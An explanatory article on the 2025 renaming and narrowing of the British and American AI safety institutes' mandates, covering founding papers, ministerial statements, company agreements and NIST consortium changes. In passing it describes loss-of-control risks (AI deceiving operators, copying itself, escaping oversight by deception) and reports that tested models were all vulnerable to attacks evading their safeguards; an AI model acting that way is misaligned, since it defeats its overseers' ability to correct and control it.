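# The narrowing of government AI safety institutes' mandates in 2025

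## What the two institutes were created to do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, researches their risks and advises officials on its findings. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license AI products or fine companies, and developers do not need its permission to release a model. The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023 and Britain launched its own the next day, both during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England.

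In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and narrowed their mandates. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both dropped bias and other harms to society from their stated work. Some people welcomed the change because a body concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and crime is easier to defend politically. Others saw a retreat from harms that AI already causes. The dispute is also relevant to a proposal by some writers to add power concentration to the list of catastrophic AI risks. By that they mean AI giving a small group, a company or a government lasting control that others cannot check. A common objection is that a longer list reduces the cause's focus and support. Because the two governments have shortened their own lists, their institutes provide a rough test of this objection.

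The 2025 changes were primarily to the institutes' mandates, meaning what they were told to work on. A mandate is set out in founding texts, ministers' statements, research agendas, budgets and agreements with companies. It can differ from the work actually done, since an institute may assign nobody to a subject it lists, or staff may continue working on a subject after ministers stop mentioning it. The founding documents are therefore good evidence of what the two governments promised in 2023, but only weak evidence of what staff worked on.

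### The British institute

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers inside government that ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. On 2 November 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, made the taskforce a permanent body and presented its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. The institute's mission was to keep Britain and the rest of humanity from being surprised by "rapid and unexpected advances" in AI. It had three functions at first: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

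The paper also set out what the early evaluations would probably cover. There were four areas:

- Misuse, meaning harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Under the heading "dual-use capabilities", evaluators would measure how much a model could help somebody commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts, or societal harms: damage to groups or to public life, as opposed to attacks and accidents. The government's examples included discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation, psychological effects and damage to democracy. Bias belongs here too. An AI system is biased, in this sense, when it treats some groups systematically worse than others, as a hiring tool would if it marked down equally good applications from women.
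- System safety and security. Here the question was whether a developer's safeguards hold, and staff would find out by attacking whole systems or by examining one safeguard at a time.
- Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Evaluators would look for the abilities that could lead there, such as deceiving the operators, making copies of itself or adapting when people try to intervene.

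In its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. It formally defined "AI safety" just as broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic.

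Bias was put on this list deliberately. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee later asked Matt Clifford, who had worked on the summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI was a safety risk, he said he thought it was. The companies did not object in public. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, welcomed "independent evaluations across the spectrum of risks" in the launch press release, although a supportive quote in a government announcement commits a company to little.

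Donelan's argument for a state body did not support all four areas equally, however, because it relied on security. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), her letter to a House of Lords committee, she wrote that only governments could run tests that touch on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge and could put private actors in legal difficulty. She made no such claim for bias. On societal impacts, the institute would build on existing work in Britain, including that of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and it might do part of the evaluation after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. That work is slower and depends more on others than checking, before release, whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, which could have made it an easier target for a minister looking for cuts.

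The areas also overlapped. Persuasion appears under misuse, as a capability that a malicious actor could exploit, and under societal impacts, as an effect on the people who talk to the system. A researcher could therefore keep studying how well chatbots change people's minds under either heading, which matters for judging how the later change of mandate affected the work.

The British government acknowledged the risk of power concentration from the start but had no programme of tests for it. Donelan warned in her foreword that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", yet none of the four evaluation areas covered this risk. The closest item on the list of sample research projects was tools for letting more people take part in development decisions.

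The founding paper put both safety and security in scope. It used "AI security" in a technical sense, to mean protecting AI models and the systems around them from attackers who want to disrupt them, damage them or steal information. The term did not cover national security or the fight against crime, which the government treated separately.

### The American institute

The American institute has a less straightforward origin, starting with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which President Joe Biden gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI. The order opens by warning that irresponsible use could worsen "societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. One of its eight principles was equity and civil rights. Another included action against dominant firms that use their control of chips, computing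 power and data to disadvantage competitors. That principle touches on the concentration of power, but as a matter of fair markets.

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks, none of which concerned bias: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human oversight by deception. The order that led to the institute's founding therefore gave broad reasons for governing AI but defined dangerous models narrowly, and a later administration that preferred the narrow view could have taken it from the order.

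The job of building the institute went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. In January 2023, NIST had released its AI Risk Management Framework, which its call for partners described as a voluntary resource that helps organisations manage the risks of their systems and make them more trustworthy (NIST, 2023). Fairness was part of the framework's purpose before the institute existed. When Biden set out his civil rights principle that October, he listed the framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among the steps his administration had already taken. The institute's task was to support the use of the framework by making it possible to measure what organisations are meant to manage under it. NIST's interest in bias therefore did not depend on the institute.

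In a notice of 2 November, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited companies, universities, non-profit groups and other government agencies to join a consortium to help with the measuring. Each member would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside partners. NIST asked members for expertise in at least one of seventeen areas, including "AI Safety", "Responsible AI", "AI Fairness", red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), psychometrics and economic analysis.

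The notice also gave the consortium nine jobs, none of which mentions bias or fairness. They include benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, guidance on red teaming, tools for authenticating digital content and secure development practices for dual-use models. The closest to fairness is a plan to study how people make sense of AI and deal with it in different settings. Fairness was originally something members could bring to the consortium, but no item of the work plan depended on it. NIST has since retitled the consortium and revised its aims, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

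The language had become more abstract by the time the institute had its own strategy. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, released a "strategic vision" in May 2024 at the opening of the second AI summit, in Seoul. Its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities around it. The summary in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* promises tests for "potential and emerging risks" but names no particular harm, so it is unclear from the summary whether bias was included.

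Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the institute focused specifically on advanced AI, especially frontier models (*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*). In *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024), Locascio, then NIST's director, presented the institute as one of three pillars of the agency's AI work, alongside an AI innovation laboratory and the use of AI in NIST's own measurement work.

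Biden then pushed the institute further towards security. In a National Security Memorandum of October 2024, he made the Commerce Department the main point of contact for AI developers who would submit models to "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing", meaning tests before public release, including assessments of biosecurity risk, according to the Center for Health Security (2024), a research centre on biological threats. According to *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an appeal by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, the institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models, and its findings would go to the president's national security adviser, among others. The 2023 order's broad language about discrimination had set the tone for the whole government, but the specific assignments the institute received a year later were mostly about dangerous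 capabilities. Some of the narrowing that people date to 2025 had therefore begun under Biden.

### Access by consent

Neither institute could make a company hand over a frontier model for testing before its release. Britain relied on a promise the leading AI firms had made to the prime minister in 2023 to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The UK government said only that it would seek the same access for the institute. It also said the institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions about release.

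On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. Institute staff and company researchers would work together on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and on ways to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as non-binding, so a company that lost interest could presumably stop cooperating.

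Companies still had reasons to take part. A government with access to classified knowledge can test a model and tell its developer things about weapons risks that the company's own staff cannot legally or practically find out. This incentive is strongest for security risks and much weaker for bias, because a firm can study how its model treats different groups without government help and may not want a government to publish the results. Because access was voluntary, both institutes had a standing reason to concentrate on what the companies found useful, regardless of the goals in their founding documents.

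Neither institute was created by legislation that fixed its duties. British ministers set up theirs through a policy paper and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the AI Security Institute remains a directorate. Its funding was to continue at the 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need. The American institute depended on Biden's executive order, which any successor could revoke. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, compared two bills that would have put such a body into law, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Center for AI Policy put the American institute's funding at $10 million, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs.

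Because the mandates were not set in law, a minister or a commerce secretary could change an institute's name, priorities and list of risks without a vote in the legislature. For the same reason, supporters of the American institute had to keep going back to Congress. In February 2026, after "safety" had been removed from the institute's name, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were reintroducing the Future of AI Innovation Act to authorize it, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

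## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in Britain

The British government changed its institute's mandate over two weeks in February 2025. The first event was the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing statement in favour of an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, but Britain and the United States refused, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance, and too little on "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later a government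 minister, writing to a member of the House of Lords, gave the same reasons in nearly the same words (Twycross, 2025).

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) quoted the remark on 13 February in a report, based on unnamed sources, that Britain was about to remove "safety" from its institute's name. Axios also quoted a statement from Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, who called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". That line does not appear in the speech he gave the next day or in the press release on the government's website. Kyle's message to the American press was therefore somewhat closer to Vance's than the official record is.

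### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. His speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, began with the economy. AI could end a decade of slow growth, he said, but only if the government reduced its risks, because businesses would not use a technology they did not trust. He then described harms already under way, such as state-sponsored hackers using AI to write malicious code and fraudsters stealing $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live video call.

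Kyle said the institute's staff did not look into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He said they were scientists and should not act as politicians. They studied whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. As evidence that the risks were growing, he cited their findings that AI models had in 2024 performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade its safeguards. The second finding is stronger evidence, since a good score on a question set does not show that a model would help a novice make a weapon.

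The government's press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The release covered weapons, cyberattacks and crime but left out loss of control, which misled some early readers. Meyer's Fortune article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), reported that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the new scope covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator". Kyle's speech contradicts both accounts.

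The Center for AI Policy explained why the choice of word could matter. In English, safety covers harm in general, including harm from faulty equipment, while security usually implies an attacker. The group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane works. The British government had also changed its own usage. The founding paper had used "AI security" as a technical term that did not cover national security or the fight against crime, but "security" in the new name meant both.

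### The agreement with Anthropic

Along with the new name, the government published an agreement that Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had signed the day before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI tools could help people find public information and services online. They would also consider AI in scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. The department would draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with its model Claude to study how AI affects work. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves later procurement decisions open.

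Under the clause concerning the institute, Anthropic and the department would continue their joint research on the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems. The clause already used the name AI Security Institute, a day before Kyle's speech. Amodei's language had also changed. In 2023 he had welcomed evaluations across the spectrum of risks, and in the 2025 press release he spoke of evaluating capabilities "in order to ensure secure deployment". Anthropic likewise wrote of "potential security risks" in its own announcement and did not mention bias. This is weak evidence of what the company wanted, because Anthropic may have just adopted the minister's new vocabulary.

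The agreement with Anthropic gave the department that houses the institute a second relationship with a company whose models the institute tests. According to Anthropic's announcement, the department later chose the company to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, at first for people looking for work. In July 2025 ministers made a similar deal with OpenAI, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). A minister who hopes for a company's help with public services has some reason not to want bad news about its models. But the Anthropic memorandum does not limit what the institute may test or report, and the same conflict of interest would exist if bias had stayed on the institute's list.

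### The letter to the Commons science committee

Kyle informed Parliament on 24 February through a written statement, which ministers use to make announcements without a debate, and a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The letter is the clearest record of the new mandate.

Kyle (2025) defined the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 list had included weapons, cybercrime and large disinformation campaigns under misuse. Kyle did not say whether the new mandate covered disinformation campaigns.

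Near the end of the letter he added risks that come "from the models themselves". He took this point from the International AI Safety Report of 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that the country must not ignore such risks as AI spread through its economy and infrastructure. The phrase refers to loss of control, which Kyle had described more strongly in Munich, saying that it "would be catastrophic". The letter gave the subject no new team or partner agency, but including it still matters because a mandate that covered only human attackers would have excluded it. The UK AI Security Institute also kept the subject. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists "autonomous systems" as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence.

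Kyle wrote in the letter that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been an explicit part of the 2023 mandate, but freedom of speech had not been one of its four areas. Kyle may have wanted to reassure people who regard work on misinformation as censorship, though he did not give this reason. Vance had said in Paris that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship". Kyle's wording left it unclear whether other societal harms, such as loss of privacy, were also excluded.

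Kyle told her that his department was dealing with the excluded matters elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", meaning solutions that involve people and organisations as well as software. He also cited the department's work on AI assurance, the practice of checking that an AI system is trustworthy and giving others reason to believe it. This partly answered Meyer, who had asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no reply by the time he published. But supporting projects that reduce bias differs from testing the most capable models for it. Kyle mentioned no staff, money or duties that would move from the institute to either programme, and he did not say which of them would handle freedom of speech.

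The most visible addition was a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute already did some of this work, but the team and the partnership were new. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how staff first work out at which stages of a crime AI would help most, then test models, then look for remedies. For one test, described in the research agenda, staff and government colleagues wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to get a larger set, put them to a range of models, and had a language model grade each response as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. The staff acknowledge that this covers only text and single requests, and that it measures whether a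 model complies. They planned to study separately whether a criminal would gain anything from the answers, by comparing people using AI with people using an internet search.

Child sexual abuse images were the press release's main example of the new team's work, yet in the research agenda the institute still described them as an emerging area it was exploring. Creating such images is illegal in Britain in all contexts, so neither developers nor child protection groups could legally test whether a model would produce them. Ministers later introduced legislation to let authorised organisations run these tests under strict conditions. According to the institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, it helped shape the legislation and published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child safety organisation.

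Kyle also described the institute's links with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It is unclear how much of this was new. In Munich he had said that the institute "will collaborate" with the defence laboratory on the scientific abilities of frontier models, but in the letter he wrote that the two already collaborated closely. The AI Now Institute, a research group, saw the partnership as a turn towards military use and objected to it.

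Finally, Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, at the start of his Munich speech as proof of how suddenly the technology could move, and he had credited American companies with leading on security. He did not say that the instruction was about China, but that is the natural reading. Including open models also affected the institute's access, because anybody can download an open model and test it without the developer's permission, while testing a closed model before release requires permission. Kyle said that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. In 2023 ministers had wanted the institute to pass information to the public as well.

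Some observers saw these changes as an expansion. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), a summary for subscribers to a regulatory news service, refers to a "broadened role" for the institute, which is accurate as far as crime is concerned.

### "Won't change" and "will not focus"

The government's two claims of 14 February are hard to reconcile, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* presents them side by side. As a description of the mandate, "won't change" is false, because the founding list included bias. Meyer found that the institute had also invited grant applications on societal harms, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce existing biases.

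Most of the institute's staff may already have been working on security before the change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle made the same argument in an interview with the broadcaster ITN, reported by Brooksl. He said he was changing the name to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and he recalled months of seeing the institute's work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers. However, Hogarth and Kyle both had an interest in making the change look small, and neither gave figures for staff or projects.

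Kyle's wording also differed between texts. In the letter he wrote that the institute "will not focus" on bias, which suggests that something would stop. In *AI Security Institute*, the written statement of the same day, Kyle (2025) used the present tense, writing that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He added that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", which suggests that nothing would stop. Neither version forbids studying bias. Even under a rule against "deciding what counts" as bias, a researcher could measure whether a model gives worse answers to one group than to another, although she would have to choose a measure.

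Both claims can be true only if the institute had been doing little work on bias. If so, its critics lost less than they feared, but dropping the subject also freed few people and little money for security. The main gain would then have been in how the institute looked to the public, companies or other governments.

### Growth, public expectations and Washington

Kyle offered growth, security and public expectations as his reasons. Growth and security support more testing for dangerous capabilities but do not explain why the institute had to drop bias. Dropping it may even hurt growth, because people who believe that AI treats them unfairly will be slow to trust it, as the Ada Lovelace Institute argued at once. Only public expectations bear directly on the exclusion of bias. Kyle said that the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", but he cited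 no survey. His remark about politicians is a better argument, because people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment and a body of scientists has no democratic authority to settle the matter. Even so, British equality law already defines discrimination, and evaluators could have used that definition.

Journalists had another explanation, that Britain was aligning itself with the United States. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) appeared the night before the speech and described Britain as changing its strategy "to better align with the US". Meyer wrote that London was falling into "lockstep" with President Donald Trump. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, counted the new name among several signs that Britain wanted to keep the Americans on side. She also reported that Onwurah's committee had asked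 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the absence of an AI safety bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. Anonymous Labour sources had told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration.

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January. In one week of February, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, Vance mocked concern about safety, and Britain took the word "safety" out of its institute's name. These events are documented, but it is an inference that Britain changed the name because of Washington. Kyle did not give Washington as a reason in the speech, the press release, the written statement or the letter, and the anonymous sources were talking about the bill. The official denials don't address the name change either. A Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US" in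 LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and Alex Norris, a minister, rejected the idea of siding with Washington in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, but both were answering questions about the Paris statement.

The dates make it unlikely that Kyle was reacting to Vance's speech. Vance spoke on 11 February. By 13 February, Kyle had signed a memorandum that used the institute's new name, and his department was ready to announce a joint team with the Home Office. Officials could hardly have arranged all that in two days, so the decision was probably made before the speech, though it could still have been a response to Trump's return to office. Efforts to rename such bodies also began before Trump's second term. In 2024 a congressional committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bipartisan bill to establish the American body as the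 Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. According to the Center for AI Policy, the bill avoided the word "safety" because some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States.

Kyle followed Vance only partly. He kept loss of control in the institute's mandate and cited Bengio's warning three days after Vance had dismissed such worries. Britain also renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own. The two governments formally aligned later, after both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, they agreed to move the partnership between their institutes "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They also planned to work together on measurement and standards for AI models and to exchange staff.

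## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States

The American institute's mandate changed over six months, from January to July 2025. President Trump, his commerce secretary, officials at NIST and White House advisers each changed part of it in a separate document. No single document set out the whole change, and Congress didn't vote on any of them. In Britain, the technology secretary changed his institute's mandate in two weeks and explained the change to Parliament in a letter.

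Like Kyle in Britain, American officials shortened the list of risks, but they also added political and commercial aims: removing "ideological bias" from AI, watching foreign competitors and defending American companies against foreign regulators. This makes the American case harder to use as evidence about the effects of a shorter list, because the institute could have won favour or lost trust through the new aims instead.

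### The orders of January

The first step was the repeal of Biden's AI order, which the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 campaign platform. The platform accused the order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" and promised to support development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead, according to The National (2026). Trump had revoked the order by 23 January 2025, three days after he took office, when he signed Executive Order 14179 to replace it.

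Trump's new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to preserve and extend American "global AI dominance", for the sake of the economy, national security and human flourishing. The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order.

Trump also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not define ideological bias, but in American policy the phrase came to mean political slant in a model's answers, such as describing one party more warmly than the other. By contrast, the bias on the British government's 2023 list concerned worse treatment of some groups.

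Trump's order required three White House officials, including the national security adviser, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, but the review covered it because it had come out of Biden's order. Trump gave the same officials 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The institute still existed, but the order that justified it was no longer in force and Trump had not yet given it a new purpose.

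### The reported layoffs of February

Laurie Locascio left NIST at the start of 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's director, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The dismissals would target employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year for federal workers.

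Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the reported plan to dismiss probationary staff could end the institute, which was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Most staff were also on probation at the NIST office that ran Biden's subsidies for semiconductor factories. The plan is therefore weak evidence that the administration wanted to end work on AI safety in particular, since dismissals based on length of service would have hit any young office. Meyer also noted that Elon Musk, whose cost-cutting team was driving such dismissals across the government, owned AI businesses that had not joined the companies working with the institute. Meyer reported no evidence that this influenced the plan.

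Critics of the plan defended the institute mainly on grounds of security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks, and that the savings would be trivial. Brad Carson, who ran the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on civil rights as well as technology, said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Security arguments could do little for employees whose jobs were at risk because of when they were hired. None of the three mentioned discrimination in the remarks Meyer quoted, and the institute's supporters were already describing it in narrower terms than Biden had.

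Howard Lutnick, confirmed as commerce secretary the day before the reports, had praised NIST at his Senate hearing three weeks earlier. He said it had some of the world's greatest scientists and that they understood AI. He wanted a "light-touch model" based on standards, as in cybersecurity, which other countries would then follow. Meyer wrote before any dismissals, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered his questions. His judgement that the institute was "effectively done for" was wrong, since Lutnick was still reorganising it in June, though that does not show how many of its staff remained.

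### The consortium agreement of March

The language of Trump's January order seems to have first reached the institute's partners through its consortium of more than 280 organisations. In March 2025, NIST sent the members an updated research agreement. Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to bring, and had asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

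The exact wording is known only through Wired's report. A month later, Emma Whitford of the regulatory news service MLex supported its general account, writing in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (2025) that Trump's directive had "begun to reach government scientists and their public partners". She saw a threat to NIST's reputation as an apolitical body.

Organisations could still practise a skill that had been removed from the list. Members needed only one of the listed skills, so an organisation that studied fairness could have qualified under another, such as explainability. The request about ideological bias was a stronger change because it set a priority for members' work. It also raised a technical problem, because measuring a departure from political neutrality requires first deciding what a neutral answer would be, and the January order contained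 no guidance on that.

NIST later changed the consortium's terms again. The table compares the skills listed in NIST's 2023 notice, in Wired's account of the March agreement, and in the invitation on NIST's website in October 2026. By then, "super intelligence" had replaced "AI" in the names of several skills.

| Skill or aim | Agreement of March 2025, as Wired reported it | Invitation of October 2026 |
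|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Removed | Absent |
| Responsible AI | Removed | Absent |
| AI fairness | Removed | Absent |
| Trustworthy AI | No change reported | Absent |
| AI red teaming | No change reported | Absent |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction | No change reported | Absent |
| Socio-technical methodologies | No change reported | Absent |
| Reducing ideological bias | Added as a priority | Absent |
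| Security vulnerabilities | No change reported | Added |
| Ten others, including metrology, governance, testing and economic analysis | No change reported | Kept |

In all, NIST dropped seven of the seventeen skills and added one. Politics could explain why it dropped fairness and responsible AI, but poorly explains why it dropped red teaming, a basic method of security testing. NIST may have thought "security vulnerabilities" covered it. Dropping "socio-technical methodologies" and "human-AI teaming" matters more for societal harms, because researchers in those fields study what happens when people and organisations use a system, rather than what it can do in a test. "Ideological bias" does not appear in the invitation, but it could still appear in the contracts that members sign.

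NIST's stated reasons for expanding its measurement of AI also changed. In 2023, they were to manage the technology's broad risks, help "protect the public and our planet", reduce market uncertainties and encourage innovation. In NIST's May 2026 announcement of the consortium's new name, deputy director Craig Burkhardt repeated much of the 2023 wording but gave innovation as the only reason. In the same announcement, NIST gave the consortium the aim of promoting AI technology developed in the United States.

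The 2023 notice described the consortium's work as "open and transparent", and the later invitation repeats the sentence without those words. The amended agreement lets members describe the consortium in public only with a short approved text, which gives its purpose as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The corresponding phrase in 2023 was "trustworthy AI and its responsible use". NIST also tells members to submit drafts of opinion articles about the consortium for clearance before publication. These rules make it harder for outsiders to learn from members what the agreement requires of them.

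NIST did not make all these changes at once. On 5 June 2025, three months after the updated agreement went out, it revised its public page *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), which still promised "trustworthy and responsible AI" and openness. Staff may have disagreed with the new language, or they may not have got round to updating the website.

The consortium's work changed less than its vocabulary, at least in some areas. In its summary of 2024, NIST (2024) listed research on chemical and biological misuse and on safeguards against people who misuse models. Two years later, it was restarting the chemical and biological group. Another of the six new groups has "Bias Effects" in its name and works on misinformation. It is working with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, to make language models useful for intelligence analysis. NIST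 thus still studies misinformation where it could mislead a government analyst.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is the nearest American equivalent to Kyle's letter, although it is only a press release. The center stayed inside NIST, but its new name replaced "safety" with "standards" and "innovation".

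Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example, and the institute had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone. His complaint makes more sense as an attack on the Biden administration's general approach to AI than as a description of what the institute did.

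The department then listed six tasks, two of which concerned security testing and guidance, areas the old institute had also worked on. The center would write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

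The department did not define "demonstrable", but the word suggests risks that testers can show in an experiment today. In cybersecurity, for instance, they can give a model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether the model finds and exploits it. In biology and chemistry, they can check whether a model correctly helps with difficult steps towards a weapon, although they cannot safely carry the work through to a finished weapon. People who think the dangers of AI are mostly speculation would probably welcome the word, since it puts the burden of proof on those who warn of them.

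The list in Lutnick's statement omitted loss of control, which Biden's order had covered and Kyle had kept in the British mandate. The statement did not exclude it, because "such as" introduces examples, and testers can demonstrate some of the relevant abilities, for example deceiving an operator in a simulated task. A director could therefore have defended studying loss of control under the statement, but could not have pointed to an instruction to do so. The list also omitted nuclear and radiological weapons, which Biden had included. Responsibility for them may have remained with the Department of Energy, one of the agencies with which the center was to coordinate its tests.

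The center was also to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already made the Commerce Department the main contact for voluntary tests before release, but Lutnick also wanted the center to help with "harnessing" the potential of commercial systems as well as securing them. A single contact saves a company from dealing with several agencies. It also gives the center a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which was already a weakness of voluntary testing. The center has since taken on this role. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication on federal contracting, it evaluates highly capable models before release on a voluntary basis and works with the intelligence agencies.

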